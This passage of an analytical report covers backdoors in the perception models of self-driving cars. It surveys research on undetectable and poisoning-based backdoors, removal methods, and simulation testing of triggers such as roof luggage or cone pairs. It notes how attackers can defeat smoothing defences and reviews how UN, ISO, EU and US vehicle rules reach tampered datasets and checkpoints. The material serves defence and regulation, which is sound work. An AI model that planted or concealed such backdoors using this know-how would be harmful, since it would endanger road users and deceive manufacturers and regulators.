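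Goldwasser and colleagues prove that backdoors in certain classifiers are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof for customers with full access to the model covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Driving models fall outside that proof because they have many layers and training changes nearly all their weights. Other researchers have extended the proof to arbitrary networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) attempts to extend the idea to pretrained image classifiers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies backdoors in deep networks that would be undetectable even to a customer with unlimited computing power. *Implementing a White-Box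 Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) found that some parts of the original construction are harder to build than the theory suggests.

The triggers in these proofs are also precise numerical changes to the input. Someone holding a sign beside a road could not easily reproduce them through a camera, although error-correcting codes can make the signature version tolerate some noise. An attacker who could alter the image inside the car's computer would not have this problem.

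The proofs also assume that the attacker trains the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot get the same protection. If ordinary training can learn the attacker's rule from m labelled examples, a defender with m examples of their own can learn it by running the same training. Training therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded when the rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

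This is encouraging for users of public datasets, but the defender needs examples of inputs that do and do not activate the backdoor. A developer who does not know the trigger will not have these examples, though investigators might after several unexplained crashes.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a developer could remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, comparing this to washing hands without first checking for germs. Developers can also try retraining or pruning the model, but neither guarantees that the backdoor is removed.

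The 2022 paper had already proposed one method, called smoothing. The developer adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers:

h̃(x) = average of h(x + noise)

A model's answer averaged over many noisy copies of an input hardly changes when a trigger is present, if the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does. The method fails if the trigger is larger than the noise. A cargo bag on a car's roof adds many points to a lidar scan, and enough noise to hide the bag would probably hide pedestrians as well. An attacker can also defeat the method by corrupting the model's answers for every input close to the one they want to affect, which makes the average wrong too.

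The 2024 paper avoids this by querying the model on random inputs that may be far from the original. For example, an attacker may have altered an addition program so that it gets 15 percent of sums wrong. A user who wants 20 + 30 picks a random number, say 7, and asks for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, then for the sum of the two answers, 27 + 23. The attacker may have corrupted 20 + 30, but cannot predict which other sums the user will ask for. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right 61 percent of the time. Repeating this with different random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

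This works because addition follows a rule that lets the user rebuild one answer from others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for tasks in which the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple rules. The method works even if the model is malicious and the defender cannot see its weights. But nobody knows a rule of this kind for recognising a pedestrian in an image, so the method cannot yet clean a perception model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work in real systems.

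TrojAI tested more practical methods and scored them by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 90 to 9 percent and accuracy from 95 to 90 percent, it removes 90 percent of the attack's success and keeps about 95 percent of the model's accuracy. Its fidelity is about 0.85.

The research institute SRI achieved one of the best results, on street-sign classifiers. Its program compares a model's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images, then corrects anything that looks like the effect of a trigger, without first determining whether the model has a backdoor. The program's fidelity was 0.97 in the results table and 0.94 in the accompanying text, while a simple pruning method scored 0.52.

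SRI trained the program on 288 sign classifiers, half of them with known patch triggers. To build an equivalent, a car maker would need a similar collection of backdoored driving models with the right kinds of trigger. When the reference images came from a different source, the attack success rate rose from 18 to 29 percent. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance remains unsolved.

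### Tests in simulation and on the road

A driving test can reveal a backdoor without any knowledge of the model's internals, but only if the trigger appears. If the trigger is present in a share q of scenes, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent scenes is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo in 913 simulated scenes. A set of that size would almost certainly include a trigger that occurs in one scene in 200, but would have less than a 1 percent chance of including one that occurs in one scene in 100,000.

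| Trigger from the experiments | Ordinary test drives | Simulation with added objects |
|---|---|---|
| Bag or suitcase on a car's roof | Likely to meet it | Easy to include |
| Delivery rider with a yellow helmet | Likely in some cities | Easy to include |
| Two cones, one upright and one on its side | Rare | Only if testers vary pairs of objects and how they lie |
| Two cars moving in a set pattern | Rare | Only if testers vary traffic manoeuvres |
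| Printed shape that works only on red cars | Very unlikely | Only if testers guess both the shape and the colour |
| Secret numerical change to the image | No | No |

Simulation lets testers add rare objects to a scene. Testing 200 objects, each in ten positions and five kinds of weather, takes 10,000 runs. Testing every pair of those objects under the same conditions takes nearly a million, even without varying how the objects lie or move. Testers could start with objects that seldom appear in the training data and that an attacker could easily place beside a road.

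Testing a model on a trigger once may not reveal tampering, because a single missed car can look like an ordinary error. Testers should repeat the scene without the suspected trigger object, and again with an independently trained model. If the results suggest that the object caused the error, they can test it at different distances and angles.

Road tests are slower than simulation but can reveal triggers that nobody thought to simulate. They also show how real sensors record an object, which a simulator may get wrong. To identify a trigger encountered by chance, such as luggage on a car's roof, the developer has to save the raw sensor data whenever the test car brakes, swerves or misses an object for no obvious reason. Engineers can then replay the scene, removing one object at a time until the error disappears.

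## What vehicle and AI rules require of manufacturers

None of the main binding rules for cars in Europe or the United States expressly requires manufacturers to check where an open dataset or pretrained model came from and whether anyone has altered it. The UN's cybersecurity regulation comes closest, because it requires manufacturers to manage supplier risks and assess every relevant threat to a vehicle. The EU's AI Act mentions data and model poisoning by name, but its duty to guard against them does not apply directly to cars.

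### UN Regulation No. 155 on cybersecurity

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a government authority must approve a new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, a process called type approval. UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of approval. Such UN regulations bind the countries that apply them, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Those countries include the EU members, Japan and South Korea, but not the United States or China. Regulation No. 155 has covered all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*.

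The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find and handle risks from development until the last vehicle leaves the road. It must then assess the risks to each vehicle type. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires the authority to refuse approval if this assessment is not exhaustive.

Paragraph 7.3.2 requires the manufacturer to identify and manage "supplier-related risks", and paragraph 7.2.2.5 requires its management system to deal with contracted suppliers and service providers. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, so they have to pass security requirements down to their suppliers. They can do this through contracts.

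A car maker can bind a labelling company by contract, but it has usually signed nothing with a university that publishes a dataset or an anonymous account on a model hub. Paragraph 7.2.2.5 is therefore poorly suited to open datasets and models. Paragraph 7.3.3 is broader. It requires the risk assessment to cover a list of threats in Annex 5 "as well as any other relevant risk", and a manufacturer would struggle to argue that a backdoor in its pedestrian detector is irrelevant.

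Three of the listed threats could describe tampering with an open artefact:

| Threat in Annex 5 | How it could apply | Mitigation in Annex 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3: someone manipulates software before an otherwise intact update | The manufacturer sends out a backdoored model in a genuine update | Secure update procedures |
| 22.2: someone introduces malicious software | Code hidden in a model file reaches the vehicle | Access control |
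| 27.1: someone engineers hardware or software to enable an attack | A supplier delivers a backdoored model | Best practices for software and hardware development |

Threat 27.1 fits best if a model's weights count as software, but the regulation does not define software or mention datasets, training data or AI. The mitigation for threat 27.1 is also vague, since a manufacturer and an assessor could disagree about whether best practice includes comparing hashes. The secure update procedures listed for threat 12.3 would deliver the backdoored model intact. Paragraph 7.3.4 partly fills these gaps by requiring another suitable mitigation wherever the listed one is insufficient. An assessor could use it to ask for evidence of where a model came from, but the regulation lets the manufacturer choose the measure.

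The authority checks the manufacturer's documents and tests a sample of its security measures on a vehicle. Those tests are unlikely to find a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know, so the documents matter more.

Manufacturers must keep everything they showed the inspectors for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. A manufacturer that submitted recordings from NVIDIA's Physical AI dataset as evidence might be unable to obey both this rule and NVIDIA's one-year licence. It would do better to submit file hashes and its label audit results, which it can keep.

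### ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO/PAS 8800

VicOne says manufacturers widely use ISO/SAE 21434 to meet Regulation No. 155. The standard appears in the regulation only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know about. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or a national rule makes it binding.

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cybersecurity engineering throughout a vehicle's life. Under clause 7, which covers work shared between companies, the customer evaluates the supplier's ability to do the work securely, and the two agree in writing who is responsible for which tasks. The standard also requires developers to gather security information about off-the-shelf components and decide whether they suit the intended use. A downloaded backbone could count as such a component, although the standard was not written with trained models in mind.

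ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a life cycle for datasets, in which developers specify what the data must contain, then collect, label, verify and maintain it. This gives a manufacturer a reason to audit labels even if it hasn't considered attackers, because a missing pedestrian label is a safety problem whether or not an attacker caused it. Such an audit could still miss poisoned examples whose labels are correct.

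### The UN regulation on automated driving

A new UN regulation will set requirements for vehicles that can handle the whole driving task in at least some conditions. It covers systems at level 3 and above, but not ordinary driver assistance. At level 3, the driver can look away from the road but may be prompted to take over.

The UN's vehicle forum voted for the regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than one fifth of them do so, the regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027 at the earliest. UN News (2026) reported that it would take effect sooner, in about a month. Its provisional number is 185. A parallel text for countries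 such as the United States and China, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a non-binding template.

The drafts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer supports it with evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests, and the authority reviews it.

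Inside Global Tech lists cybersecurity among the draft's technical requirements but does not mention checking where training data comes from. An assessor who doubts a safety case could still ask how the manufacturer knows its training data is sound. Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data. This could help investigators reconstruct a crash, but it may not include the raw images they would need to identify a trigger.

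Some regulators want to go further. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an AI management system covering the life cycle of their data, model development and later changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UK suggested considering approval of a driving system separately from the vehicle it goes into. A supplier could then face its own independent audit, but the UK also warned that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

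A separate UN working group on AI in vehicles includes data poisoning among the 23 risks described in its draft catalogue of April 2026. GlobalAutoRegs records a British proposal to add poor management of the AI supply chain. The group's documents are non-binding drafts, but they show that regulators have identified data poisoning as a risk, so a manufacturer could not easily claim that it was unforeseeable.

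### The EU AI Act

Under the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning, and on "pre-trained components used in training", which it calls model poisoning. The quoted phrase describes a backdoored checkpoint more exactly than anything in Regulation No. 155.

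Cars are mostly exempt from Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The EU's type-approval laws for vehicles are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions, not including Article 15, apply to high-risk AI in products covered by Section B laws.

The Act affects cars indirectly, through vehicle law. Articles 107 and 109 require the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it adopts certain detailed vehicle rules about AI safety components. The EU already has such rules for fully automated vehicles. The text on EUR-Lex requires a safety management system and sets criteria for judging a manufacturer's tests. The Commission could add a duty to guard against poisoning when it revises these rules, but the Act doesn't require it to copy the high-risk requirements into them and sets no deadline.

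The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July. It moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and the second to AI in regulated products. Article 15 would not have applied directly to car makers even without the amendment, so neither date requires them to start complying with it.

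### The US rule on Chinese and Russian software

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. The road safety agency NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027. The binding federal rule that most directly affects the software supply chain is a national security rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

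The rule bars manufacturers from knowingly importing or selling connected vehicles whose driving or communications software comes from companies or people under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. It covers vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kilograms). The software ban starts with model year 2027 and does not apply to cars already on the road. The ban on communications hardware starts with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts that have no model year.

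Software made before 17 March 2026 is exempt if no Chinese or Russian entity alters it after that date, according to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026). Manufacturers can apply for a specific authorization to use banned software. Since June, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Authorization 3* (2026) has also allowed them to use listed software from suppliers on an approved register, but they must still declare it.

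The manufacturer files a declaration of conformity at least 60 days before it first imports or sells each model year. An authorised person certifies that the covered software has no prohibited link to China or Russia and that the company has investigated its supply chain. A false statement can bring criminal penalties. Suppliers do not normally file anything, but the manufacturer must take all possible measures to ensure that suppliers give the government their documents on request. A US supplier that installs an automated driving system in a finished vehicle for sale can count as a manufacturer.

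eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) requires the records to identify at least the author, time, component name and supplier of every proprietary addition to the software. A bill of materials is one way to keep these records, but the bureau dropped an earlier plan to make manufacturers submit one with the declaration, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*. Software updates alone do not require a new declaration, so a manufacturer could replace its perception model after the sale without filing again, as long as the information about the software's source remained accurate.

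Open-source software is exempt if all its human-readable source code is available for anyone to use, change and redistribute. The exemption ends if someone modifies the software for proprietary purposes and does not share the result. A manufacturer can therefore use an unmodified open-source library from China, but may lose the exemption by adapting it privately.

### Whether datasets and weights count as software

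The US definition of covered software refers to "software-based components" that run on the vehicle's main processors and directly enable automated driving or connectivity. It does not mention datasets or model weights. A dataset stays in the data centre, so it almost certainly falls outside the definition. The same reasoning would exclude a Chinese model used only to label training images, such as the local copy of Qwen that one NVIDIA tool can use.

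Weights are harder to classify because a processor does not execute them as instructions, yet a finished perception model cannot work without them. A manufacturer is safest treating the complete model in the car, including its weights, as a software-based component. The open-source exemption is then difficult to use, because billions of numbers are not human-readable source code. Even if a downloaded model qualified, a company that fine-tuned it and kept the new weights private would probably lose the exemption.

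The rule also does little against tampering, because it restricts software according to who made it. A manufacturer may need permission to use an untampered model from a Chinese laboratory. If a thief adds a backdoor to an American publisher's model, the manufacturer can still truthfully certify that it knows of no link to China or Russia. The rule could help against an attacker working for either government only if the manufacturer knew of the connection or ignored obvious signs of one.

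### Government guidance on AI data

The most direct official advice is voluntary. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, record the provenance of their data, check hashes when storing or moving it, and use digital signatures to authenticate changes. It also discusses the expired-domain attack on datasets published as lists of links.

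Instead of inventing its own contract terms, a manufacturer can ask a supplier to follow this public guidance. In 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the G7 countries also set out a shared vision for software bills of materials that cover AI. Like the data guidance, this vision creates no legal duty.

### A backdoored checkpoint from a hub

Suppose a German supplier downloads a lidar detector from a model hub. An unknown person has planted a backdoor that makes it miss any car with a cargo bag on its roof. The supplier fine-tunes the detector on its own clean recordings, but the backdoor survives. A car maker then buys the finished detector for a level 3 system and plans to sell the car in Europe and the United States as a 2028 model.

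| Instrument | Force in this case | Would it reach the checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Binding in Europe | Yes, through supplier risks and the risk assessment |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary, unless the contract requires it | Yes, if the companies treat the checkpoint as a component |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, unless the contract requires it | Partly, but its dataset checks would find nothing wrong with the supplier's clean recordings |
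| UN automated driving regulation | Not in force before late January 2027 | Indirectly, through the safety case |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not directly applicable to the car | Only if the Commission adds a similar duty to vehicle law |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Binding from model year 2027 | Only as a question of Chinese or Russian origin, and only if weights count as software |
| *AI Data Security* | Voluntary | Its advice on provenance and hashes would apply to the training data and could be extended to the checkpoint |

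Under Regulation No. 155, the car maker is responsible for managing this risk even though it did not download the checkpoint itself. It should ask the supplier which checkpoint it started from, who published it, which revision it downloaded and what the file's hash was. From the answers, the car maker would learn that an unknown person trained part of its detector, which is a good reason to demand backdoor tests or a different starting model. The answers alone would not reveal a backdoor already in the published file.

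If the car maker never asks the supplier about the original checkpoint, the authority may object that the car maker has not managed its supplier risks, but only if the assessor notices the omission. The question is even less likely to come up with the US declaration. Because the supplier's fine-tuning is a proprietary addition, the records must name the German company but need not identify who uploaded the original checkpoint.

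If test drivers discover the fault after the car has gone on sale, Regulation No. 155 requires the car maker to deal with the threat within a reasonable time and to report relevant new attacks to the authority at least once a year. The authority can withdraw the cybersecurity certificate of a car maker whose response is inadequate. To find out which other vehicles are affected, the car maker would need a record of every model derived from that checkpoint, but the regulation does not specifically require one.
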